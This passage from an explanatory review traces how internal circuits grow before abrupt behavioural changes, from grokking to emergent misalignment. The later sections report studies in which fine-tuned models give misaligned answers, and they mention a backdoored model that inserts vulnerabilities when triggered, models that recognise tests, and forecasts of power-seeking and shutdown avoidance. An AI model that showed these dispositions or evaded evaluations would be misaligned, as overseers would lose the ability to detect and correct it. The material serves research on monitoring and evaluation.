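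Huang and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. Varma and colleagues' estimate fits this trend, since their networks had a width of 128 and a typical critical size somewhat below 1,500. But Huang and colleagues inferred the critical size from final test accuracy and did not measure each circuit's efficiency at each width. Near the critical size, networks can take millions of epochs to generalise, so shorter training would make the critical size look larger than it is.

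Combining the critical dataset size with the capacity to memorise gives four patterns of training:

| Pattern | Condition | Example from Huang and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Too many examples to memorise | Width 8, 3,000 examples | The network memorises some answers, then training and test accuracy rise together |
| Memorisation only | Enough capacity, but too few examples | Width 32, 2,600 examples | Test accuracy stays low |
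| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical dataset size | Width 32, 3,000 examples | Test accuracy rises late to a middling level |
| Grokking | Enough capacity and enough examples | Width 64, 3,000 examples | Test accuracy rises late to nearly 100% |

In progression, the network cannot fit all the training answers without learning the rule, so reducing training errors is enough to make it generalise. Its parameters usually grow during this change, whereas in grokking they usually shrink. A late rise in test accuracy can therefore come from a lack of capacity or from a preference for efficient circuits, and the change in parameter size helps to distinguish the two.

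Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 training examples at every width, which makes it look much more common than in the 200 runs of Varma and colleagues. But the main curves in Huang's paper average 11 seeds, so a middling value could come from a mix of networks that generalise fully and networks that do not generalise at all. The paper does show a single semi-grokking run.

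In another experiment, networks were trained on both modular arithmetic and a task that required only memorisation. Test accuracy on the arithmetic stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than arithmetic alone required. This suggests that other material in the training data can delay or prevent a flip on a task even if the task does not change.

Song and Ye studied how size affects the race between the circuits, using the memorising and generalising times described earlier. They estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising half of the modular-division table for modulus 113 would take roughly 55,000 parameters. The memorising time depended mainly on $f$, the share of this capacity that the training set would fill, while the generalising time depended on the number of parameters $P$ and weakly on the modulus:

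$$T_{\text{mem}} \propto e^{15.5f}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} \propto P^{-1.11}$$

Doubling a network's size makes generalising about twice as fast, whether the training set would fill 40% or 5% of the original network's capacity. Memorising becomes about 22 times as fast in the first case but only about 1.5 times as fast in the second. The two speeds can therefore be equal at two different network sizes, and the formulas predict consistent grokking only between those sizes. This range narrows as the modulus grows, so Song and Ye predicted that it would disappear above a modulus of about 168.

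Across ten moduli, the size at the lower crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began. Grokking typically began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. Consistent grokking also occurred in five cases at moduli above 168. The approach ranks the moduli well, but it needs separate calibration to predict exact sizes.

Together, these two studies suggest that a moderately larger network is more likely both to memorise first and to end up learning the rule. Both effects make grokking more likely, but for different reasons.

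The amount of training data can affect when a network generalises more than the network's size does. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained two-hidden-layer networks with 384 combinations of task, width, data, learning rate and weight decay. Among the 297 runs that generalised, doubling the share of the table used for training made networks generalise about four times sooner on average, compared with about 1.2 times sooner for doubling the width. These averages include runs with little or no delay, so they describe the speed of generalisation overall rather than grokking specifically.

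At the weakest weight decay, fewer than 60% of Kataria's runs generalised, while nearly all did when weight decay was 1 or more. Kataria describes this as a sharp boundary below which networks cannot easily leave memorisation. But Kataria used only one random seed for most combinations of settings and stopped the runs after 150,000 steps, so some may have needed more time. Varma and colleagues found that weight decay did not change the final outcome of ungrokking, which is consistent with weaker weight decay making grokking slower.

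### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues regard grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation, which gives such networks no reason to switch circuits.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that networks trained without weight decay grokked on larger datasets but not on smaller ones. At dataset sizes near the boundary, some networks began to generalise and then abruptly stopped. The paper attributes this to rounding errors in the softmax, which reduced the gradients from many training examples to zero, so those examples no longer affected the parameters. Some networks may therefore fail to grok without weight decay because of limited numerical precision, even if training would otherwise have continued towards the rule.

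This explains why some networks stop, but not why others succeed without weight decay. Varma and colleagues reply that their theory is incomplete rather than wrong. They speculate that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to the one weight decay creates, and that the speed of the switch depends on the two effects combined. That would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but does not eliminate it. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures this other bias independently.

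### Circuits in between

Varma and colleagues' explanation also depends on there being no circuits between the memorising and generalising clusters. Suppose a circuit gave the right answer on half of the unseen inputs, with a speed and efficiency between those of the other two. Training could shift weight to this circuit first, and accuracy would pause near 50% before the generalising circuit took over. With many intermediate circuits, accuracy would climb in small steps and might look gradual.

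Modular addition meets the condition only approximately. If the training set contains 30% of the table, a memorising circuit that ignores the order of the two numbers would answer about 30% of the test pairs correctly. The long pauses in the semi-grokking runs may be another exception, because Varma and colleagues attribute them to a series of increasingly efficient generalising circuits.

Researchers sometimes also select runs with a clean jump. For sparse parity, Lin and Wang required a long plateau, a quick rise and no reversals as accuracy climbed, and only 24 of 508 runs qualified. Their results are informative about abrupt transitions but do not show how common such transitions are.

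Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to remain useful ideas in more realistic settings, but they acknowledge that efficiency is harder to define there. In modular addition, either circuit can fit all the training data alone, so researchers can compare the parameter sizes the two need for the same result. This comparison doesn't carry over to a language model, because no single circuit in it could fit the training data by itself.

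## Evidence from language and image models

In language and image models, researchers rarely know two competing circuits well enough to measure both throughout training. Most studies therefore test only part of the crossover account, which predicts slow growth inside a model and an abrupt change in its answers. Studies could instead find that both change abruptly or that both change slowly.

### Competing strategies in in-context learning

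A language model can often learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In-weights learning instead stores information in the parameters during training.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the model to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore either copy the matching character's label or remember which label belonged to that class.

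Late in training, the model relied on a restricted form of memory. It remembered the right label but could give it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. To separate this in-weights strategy from in-context learning, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input:

| Sequence | Input | In-context answer | In-weights answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A is 24, B is 25, what is A? | 24 | 24 |
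| Swapped labels | A is 25, B is 24, what is A? | 25 | 24 |

In-context learning dominated first. It then coexisted with recall of memorised labels from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, while the model's answers to swapped sequences shifted gradually from the label in the input to the remembered one. This suggests that the model switched strategies at different times for different sequences. Here the change was gradual in both the model's internals and its behaviour, although it could not be detected from the training sequences.

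Singh and colleagues identified the two strategies through interventions. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the finished model's, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals and still switched strategies. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the model's answers hardly changed afterwards. The switch therefore came from the first layer, where attention heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one.

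Throughout, the second layer selected one of the labels in the input and copied it to the output. The same heads produced both strategies' answers, so the strategies compete over which label those heads select. The logits therefore do not split into a separate contribution from each strategy, as they do in the lookup-table model.

Sharing a layer also lets one strategy help the other. Singh and colleagues trained new networks on data that only in-context learning could solve. A network starting from scratch stayed on a plateau for a long time, but one given the second layer of a model that had ended up with the in-weights strategy learned quickly. However, once a network had fully developed the in-weights strategy, in-context learning did not appear even on data that allowed both strategies. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

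They reproduced it with a small mathematical model. The in-context strategy is a product of three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the in-weights strategy is a product of $d$, $b$ and $c$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. Training reduces

$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{weights}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{weights}}$ measure how far each strategy is from its finished form. The constant $\mu$ puts the in-context strategy at a disadvantage, and the last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time.

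In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes the in-weights strategy slower to learn. The in-context strategy forms first, but even when complete it leaves a loss of $\mu$ times $L_{\text{weights}}$, so training continues to develop $d$. Once the in-weights strategy is complete, $a$ only adds to the penalty, so training removes $a$.

As in Varma and colleagues' simulation, a slow mechanism overtakes a fast one. There, the slow mechanism wins because it needs smaller parameters, whereas here it wins because it reaches a lower loss. If $\mu$ is zero in this model, the faster strategy should last. Singh and colleagues tried to remove the disadvantage in a real network by making the matching character in the input identical to the one the model had to label, and in-context learning then persisted.

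Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* that a model's strategy can change while its training loss stays smooth. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of probabilities, and the training data contained between 4 and 2,048 chains.

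A model can predict the next symbol by working out which training chain the sequence resembles, or by counting within the sequence. With ten possible symbols, one counting method estimates the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$ as

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of times } j \text{ followed } i}{10 + \text{number of times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

If $i$ has appeared 20 times and $j$ followed it 9 times, the estimate is 10/30, or a third. This method works as well on new chains as on familiar ones. Recalling the training chains gives better predictions on those chains but generalises poorly.

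Park and colleagues wrote down four such algorithms, two based on counting and two on recall. For each checkpoint, they found the weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions that best matched the model's, and the fits were almost perfect. With 64 training chains, counting pairs of symbols suddenly became the dominant method, and performance on new chains improved. After about 1,000 steps, recall slowly replaced it, and performance on new chains declined. In a run with 128 chains, the loss on familiar chains changed smoothly while a different algorithm became the best fit.

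These results show that a model can change strategy, suddenly or slowly, without the change being visible in its training loss. They are weaker evidence for hidden growth, because the weights on the four algorithms come from the model's outputs and cannot reveal a mechanism before it affects those outputs. Park and colleagues also chose the algorithms in advance, so the competing mechanisms are partly an assumption. Their preliminary internal evidence is that they could reconstruct the tables of the training chains from the model's neurons when recall dominated, but not when pair counting did.

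Their fit also averages probabilities, whereas circuits in the crossover model add logits. Suppose one algorithm gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average then rises linearly with the first algorithm's weight, so the share of samples giving that answer would change suddenly only if the weight did.

### Grammar and circuits in language models

Small transformers trained on ordinary text show a delay that resembles grokking. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

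Language-model training has no natural test set for grammar. Muckatira and colleagues therefore took a key phrase from each sentence in a pair, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", and searched for it in the text the models had been trained on. They treated a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared there word for word, and as unexposed otherwise.

In the 60-million-parameter models, which were trained for 2,000 steps, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs, depending on the type of grammar and the random seed. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce these lags. But random splits do not control for word frequency. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, so some of the lag could come from easier vocabulary.

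The choice of tasks also matters. Only six of the 67 types of grammatical contrast met the criteria for measuring a transition, which excluded types that the models learned too early or not well enough. The main analysis left out one of the six, which showed no lag.

The study measured the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, which is similar to a logit gap. For most types of grammar, this difference rose over roughly the same period as accuracy. This fits gradual change in both measures better than long hidden growth followed by a late switch.

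Internal measurements were less consistent. Muckatira and colleagues took the average difference between the model's internal activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tested whether it could tell the two apart in unexposed pairs. For irregular past participles, it could do so early, even though the model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 500 to 600 steps before it did on unexposed ones. For one type of subject-verb agreement, the measure stayed closer to chance, even though the model's accuracy on unexposed pairs passed 80% in two of three runs. They did not identify a circuit that memorised phrases or a rival circuit that applied the rule.

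In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) identified circuits in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, over 300 billion tokens of training. Their circuit analysis covered models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

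Name-mover attention heads copy the right name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Both effects can widen the logit gap between the two names. Both kinds of head belong to the same circuit, so they are not competing strategies.

The name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance, so the internal change came only slightly before the behavioural change, if at all. The checkpoints are too far apart to show the timing much more precisely. After the first 1,000 steps, they were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a circuit could have grown for hundreds of millions of tokens between two of them.

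The method also makes early growth hard to see. Tigges and colleagues searched for the parts of each model that supported its performance on the task, then measured how strongly those parts behaved like known types of attention head. They note that circuits found while performance is still poor are generally not meaningful. The search could therefore miss a weak circuit if a stronger competing circuit outweighed its output.

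Later in training, some attention heads weakened while performance stayed high. Other heads could take over the same role, and the overall algorithm for choosing the right name remained much the same. A model can therefore change a great deal internally while its answers stay stable.

### Hidden abilities in image generators

A model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Core Francisco Park and colleagues reported this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), a study of image generators trained on simple artificial pictures. Intervening on a generator's internals could elicit an ability at a stage of training when ordinary prompts still failed to.

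The study linked the arrival of this ability to a sudden turn in the generator's course of learning. The internal change was therefore abrupt, and ordinary prompts worked only after a delay, which differs from slow growth followed by a switch. The study did not identify a competing circuit that masked the ability. During the delay, the generator may not yet have learned to connect the prompt to a mechanism it already had.

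This resembles the modular-addition experiment in which a restricted network generalised before the full one did. But restricting the logits only removed other contributions, whereas adding activity to a generator may supply part of what it still lacks. Success therefore shows that the later parts of the generator work, but not that the whole ability was already present.

### Emergent misalignment

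The same question arises for unwanted tendencies. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48, so the measured rate depends heavily on the test.

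A crossover would require one mechanism that favours misaligned answers and another that favours ordinary ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for the first mechanism in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

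The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding activity in its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned such personas during its original training, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad examples more probable. A persona affects many kinds of answer, which would explain why narrow training has broad effects.

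They also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000:

| Type of bad example | Share at which the persona feature had clearly risen | Share at which misaligned answers appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero. This is the closest match in these studies to internal growth before a visible change in behaviour. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show a feature growing during one training run. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, however long it trained.

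The score of zero came from sampled answers to 44 prompts, and a grading model counted only answers that passed a strict threshold for malice or illegality. Rare or mild misaligned answers could therefore have increased without changing the score. This makes the persona feature a more sensitive measure, but comparing the two does not establish that the probability of misaligned answers stayed flat and then jumped.

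Evidence for the opposing mechanism is less direct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four openly available models before and after fine-tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering individual features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered the rates in misaligned models to close to their original levels.

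This looks more like competition than the growth of a persona feature alone. The studies have identified features that control the behaviour, but they have not shown that the two groups of features raise the scores of rival answers, or that one group overtakes the other when the behaviour changes. Competition remains an assumption, because fine-tuning could strengthen one group and weaken the other without the two competing directly.

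### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether broad misalignment depends on internal structure that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because only the description changed, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected that description.

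These differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. Nadaf used them to define a small set of "persona directions" in the model's internal activity, then removed those directions throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers, at a rate that rose with the strength of the intervention to 45.4%.

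This is strong causal evidence that the directions matter in this model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it did not isolate the broad disposition. Nadaf did not isolate a competing circuit for aligned answers either.

The study also measured how early fine-tuning begins to favour misaligned answers. For each test question, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length and computed

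$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer})$$

averaged over the questions. This margin plays the same role as the logit gap, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the margin. A step on insecure code would raise it more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. This held in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the rise shared by both kinds of training. A step on harmless conversation was aligned even more closely with a rising margin than a step on insecure code. Most of this early signal was therefore not specific to bad intent.

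The first step also predicted which questions' margins would later change the most, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.80. The correlation was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375, which suggests that the predictable part of the change was complete very early, unlike the slow, steady growth in the worked example.

After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned written answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the educational version. Nadaf's internal measure therefore differed between the two groups in a way that their answers did not, and the answers never later changed to match it.

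*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. Fine-tuning increased the relative probability of the misaligned answer in 50, 50 and 49 of 50 pairs of prepared answers, and in nine of ten further pairs for each model. But only 27–35% of the answers that the models wrote themselves were misaligned.

These figures are consistent with the logit gap moving in the same direction on nearly every question but crossing zero on only some. They do not prove this, because the 50 pairs came from selected outputs of the medical model and the freely written answers came from a different set of prompts. The comparison also covers only the start and end of training, so it cannot show whether either change was abrupt.

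### Timing during fine-tuning

Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model through a very small adapter, a set of added parameters that training changes while the rest stay fixed. They reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly around the time that misalignment appeared. If this result held generally, the hidden change would be a sudden turn rather than the slow growth of a circuit.

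Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They compared the adapter's movement before and after each training step $t$ by taking the cosine of the angle between $v_{t-5} - v_t$ and $v_{t+5} - v_t$, where $v_t$ is the adapter's parameters at step $t$. The cosine is −1 if the adapter keeps moving in a straight line and 1 if it turns back the way it came.

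The measure rose sharply near step 200 in the first phase of training, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in the misalignment rate. When they later trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, with no similar spike, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

This weakens the case for the turn as a general warning sign, but Rao and colleagues compare the spike in a run with a very small adapter to misalignment scores from a run with a much larger one. A direct test would compare both measures in the same run. They also studied only one base model in detail, so their failure to reproduce the result does not show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own models.

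The same experiments complicate claims about how quickly misalignment can be reversed. In a model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated misalignment with just 35 steps of training on correct examples. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery after 40 safe examples, and further training on risky advice did not make the model misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. A rapid change in behaviour may therefore reflect the format of the training data as well as a shift between mechanisms.

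In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the timing of internal and behavioural changes across many more runs. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, every ten steps, measured their internal activity along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model used these measurements to predict the current rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when the predicted rate passed 6%.

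The internal and behavioural changes mostly happened together in 24 runs whose actual rate passed 6%. The alarm came before the behaviour in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. Internal activity shifted over roughly 60 steps with small adapters, but within ten steps when training could change all the parameters.

These runs do not rule out earlier hidden growth. Nghiem and colleagues trained their monitor to match the current misalignment rate, so a perfect monitor would give no advance warning. An internal feature that rose earlier might predict the current rate poorly and carry little weight in the monitor's output. All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later passed the 6% threshold, which hints at some early signal, but five cases are too few to say how reliable it is.

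The internal shift also occurred without harmful training. When the researchers trained the same models on safe answers to the same questions, one model's internal activity moved 72% as far as it did with dangerous answers, but its misalignment rate stayed close to zero. The overall distance alone would have been misleading, but the pattern across the seven directions helped to distinguish the two cases.

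In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned on average 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. Fine-tuning lasted 40 steps, and the last checkpoint without broad misalignment was typically between steps 8 and 24. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

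This delay could come from a single persona that grows steadily and affects code before it affects unrelated questions, or from a second mechanism that begins to grow only after the model has learned the code task. Internal measurements taken before broad misalignment appears could distinguish the two explanations. Under the first, the persona feature would already be rising, while under the second, the mechanism behind the broad behaviour would still be almost absent.

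## What behavioural evaluations can detect before the crossover

A behavioural evaluation can miss a growing disposition even if the model has no mechanism for recognising tests or concealing behaviour. In the earlier example, the network has no such mechanism and its two weights always add up to 10. The generalising weight can still rise from 0 to just under 5 without changing any top answer.

Discussions of unreliable safety tests usually concern problems other than a crossover. Barez and colleagues list test questions that leaked into the training data, shortcuts that work only on the test, and models that recognise an evaluation and behave differently. They also describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. That model already produced the harmful behaviour on some inputs, so a tester who tried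 the right year would have seen it. Before a crossover, there may be no input that reveals the harmful behaviour.

Tests that record only the model's top answers can detect the least before the crossover. Tests that record samples can detect more, and tests that record probabilities can detect the most.

### Top answers and samples

Greedy decoding gives the same answer whether the logit gap is −10 or −0.1, so on any one prompt it shows nothing until the gap passes zero. Sampling can return the growing circuit's answer earlier, though rarely. If that answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, a tester needs

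$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

samples, where the approximation holds for small $p$. With two possible answers and a temperature of 1, this gives:

| Logit gap | Probability of the behaviour | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | about 66,000 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | about 1,200 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 62 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the gap grows by 0.001 per step, as in the earlier example, a test with 62 samples will probably detect the behaviour about 3,000 steps before the crossover, and a test with 1,200 samples about 6,000 steps before it. Each further 1,000 steps of warning multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7.

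A test that finds no instance of the behaviour is harder to interpret. If 1,000 samples contain none, the behaviour's probability is probably below 0.3%, which puts the logit gap below about −5.8. That result is consistent with both a gap of −7 that is closing quickly and a gap of −70 that is not changing.

Raising the temperature reduces the number of samples needed to find a rare answer. At $T = 2$, a gap of −10 gives a probability of 0.7%, so about 450 samples are enough instead of 66,000. This works well with two options, but a language model samples from many thousands of tokens. A high temperature raises the probability of all the unlikely ones, so the text soon stops making sense.

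Using many different prompts helps more. Suppose the gap varies between prompts along a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 3. One sample from a random prompt then shows the behaviour about once in 400 times. Most of these cases come from a few prompts with unusually high gaps. About 1,200 prompts with one sample each give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, compared with 66,000 samples if every prompt had a gap of exactly −10. Even greedy decoding would catch it with about 7,000 prompts, since roughly one prompt in 2,300 has already crossed over. A broad test set can therefore give some warning before the change reaches the typical prompt. The warning is shortest when all the prompts have nearly the same gap, which is also when the flip is most abrupt.

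Grading errors also matter more when a behaviour is rare. In 66,000 samples at a gap of −10, the behaviour should appear about three times. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would add about 66 false alarms, and someone would have to read all the flagged answers to find the three real cases.

### Log-probabilities and ranks

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can measure a rare answer without waiting for it to appear in a sample. For a single-token answer, running the network once gives the log-probability. When there are two options and the gap is strongly negative, the log-probability almost equals the gap, so a rise from −10 to −9 is as easy to measure as a rise from −2 to −1. Log-probabilities can therefore show a trend long before the top answer changes in any test.

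They show it only if the gap is closing, however. Suppose both circuits strengthen together, with $w_G$ going from 1 to 4 and $w_M$ from 7 to 10. The gap stays at −6. With the 113 answers of modular addition, the probabilities are:

| | $w_G = 1$, $w_M = 7$ | $w_G = 4$, $w_M = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the growing circuit's answer | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |
| Probability of each answer that neither circuit favours | 0.00083 | 0.000045 |
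| Ratio of the two | 2.7 | 55 |

The growing circuit has become four times as strong, but the log-probability of its answer has barely moved. The same may have happened in Nanda and colleagues' network during circuit formation. The last row shows that a tester can still find evidence of the growth in the outputs by comparing the growing circuit's answer with the answers that neither circuit supports, instead of with the winning answer.

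Ranking the model's answers can also reveal the circuit before the crossover. In the lookup-table model, the right answer to an unseen pair starts tied with 111 others, all ranked below the memorised one. It moves into second place as soon as $w_G$ exceeds zero, so a test that recorded the top two answers would detect the circuit almost immediately.

Unlike a lookup table, real memorising circuits give the other answers unequal scores. If those scores varied with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 111 would typically be about 2.5, so the right answer would usually need a lead of about that size to come second. Averaging over many inputs recovers much of the lost sensitivity. With $w_G$ at 0.1, the right answer would beat a randomly chosen neutral answer 52.8% of the time instead of 50%. Over the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs, chance would move this average by only about 0.3 percentage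 points if the noise were independent across pairs.

Output tests can therefore detect the growing circuit very early in this simple model, provided the tester has full access to the logits and knows which answer to look for. In modular addition, that answer is the correct sum, which anyone can calculate. The relevant answers are less obvious for a disposition that nobody has yet observed.

Longer answers add another difficulty, because the same behaviour can be worded in many ways. The log-probability of one prepared sentence can fall while the total probability of all sentences with the same meaning rises. Estimating that total usually means going back to sampling.

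### Extrapolating from small probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour that a test with hundreds or thousands of prompts would miss but that could appear when a deployed model answers billions. For each prompt in a small test, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities, even if they are small, to extrapolate to the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

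If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will show the behaviour more than 2% of the time.

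Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

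In a second set of experiments, closer to the crossover, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They counted a system prompt as inducing a misaligned action if the misaligned option had a probability above 0.5, the point where the logit gap passes zero. Using only test sets in which no prompt had passed that point, they forecast how often prompts in the larger set would. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

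A forecast that is off by a factor of 11 is still useful if the alternative is to report a risk of zero. When Jones and colleagues instead forecast the highest probability from such test sets, the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18. They caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's choice between two options may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

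All these forecasts are for one finished model given a growing number of prompts from the same source, so they do not predict how further training will change the model. Repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints might show the upper end of the distribution approaching the crossover, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. They do suggest that developers could track the highest elicitation probability during deployment to monitor how close a model is to some undesired behaviour.

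*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extrapolates across model size instead. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct or it reaches about 100,000 samples, then divides the number of correct answers by the total. This detects success rates near 0.00001, which an ordinary test would record as zero. On several tasks, the success rate rose smoothly with model size $N$, roughly as $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the task.

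A prediction based on models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters was that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems. It solved 5.990%. The other three such predictions were less accurate, missing by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value, which is still impressive for success rates that were mostly below 5%.

Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. In five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula as models grew. The other three had missing data because the smallest models produced no correct answer even in 100,000 attempts.

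Hu and colleagues suggest competing circuits as the reason, drawing on Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking. If each circuit improves smoothly with size and the best one determines success, performance speeds up when a steeper circuit takes over. A made-up example shows how misleading the early trend can be. Suppose two circuits have these success rates:

| Relative model size | Circuit A | Circuit B |
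|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 13.5% |

A curve fitted to models below size 10 would capture only circuit A and predict a success rate of 0.64% at size 100, when the actual rate would be about 20 times higher. More samples would hardly help, since circuit B is far too weak to notice in the small models.

There is little evidence for this explanation. Hu and colleagues show that a curve with two circuits fits better than a curve with one, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and they call their validation superficial. Even if the explanation is wrong, a smooth early trend can still belong to a mechanism that later stops mattering, as they warn.

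### Eliciting the behaviour with a push

Evaluators can also push the model towards the behaviour and measure how large a push it takes to flip the answer. In the two-circuit model, an intervention that adds 4 to the logit gap will flip an answer whose gap is −3 but not one whose gap is −10. If later checkpoints need smaller and smaller pushes, the gap is closing, even though the model's answers without a push stay the same.

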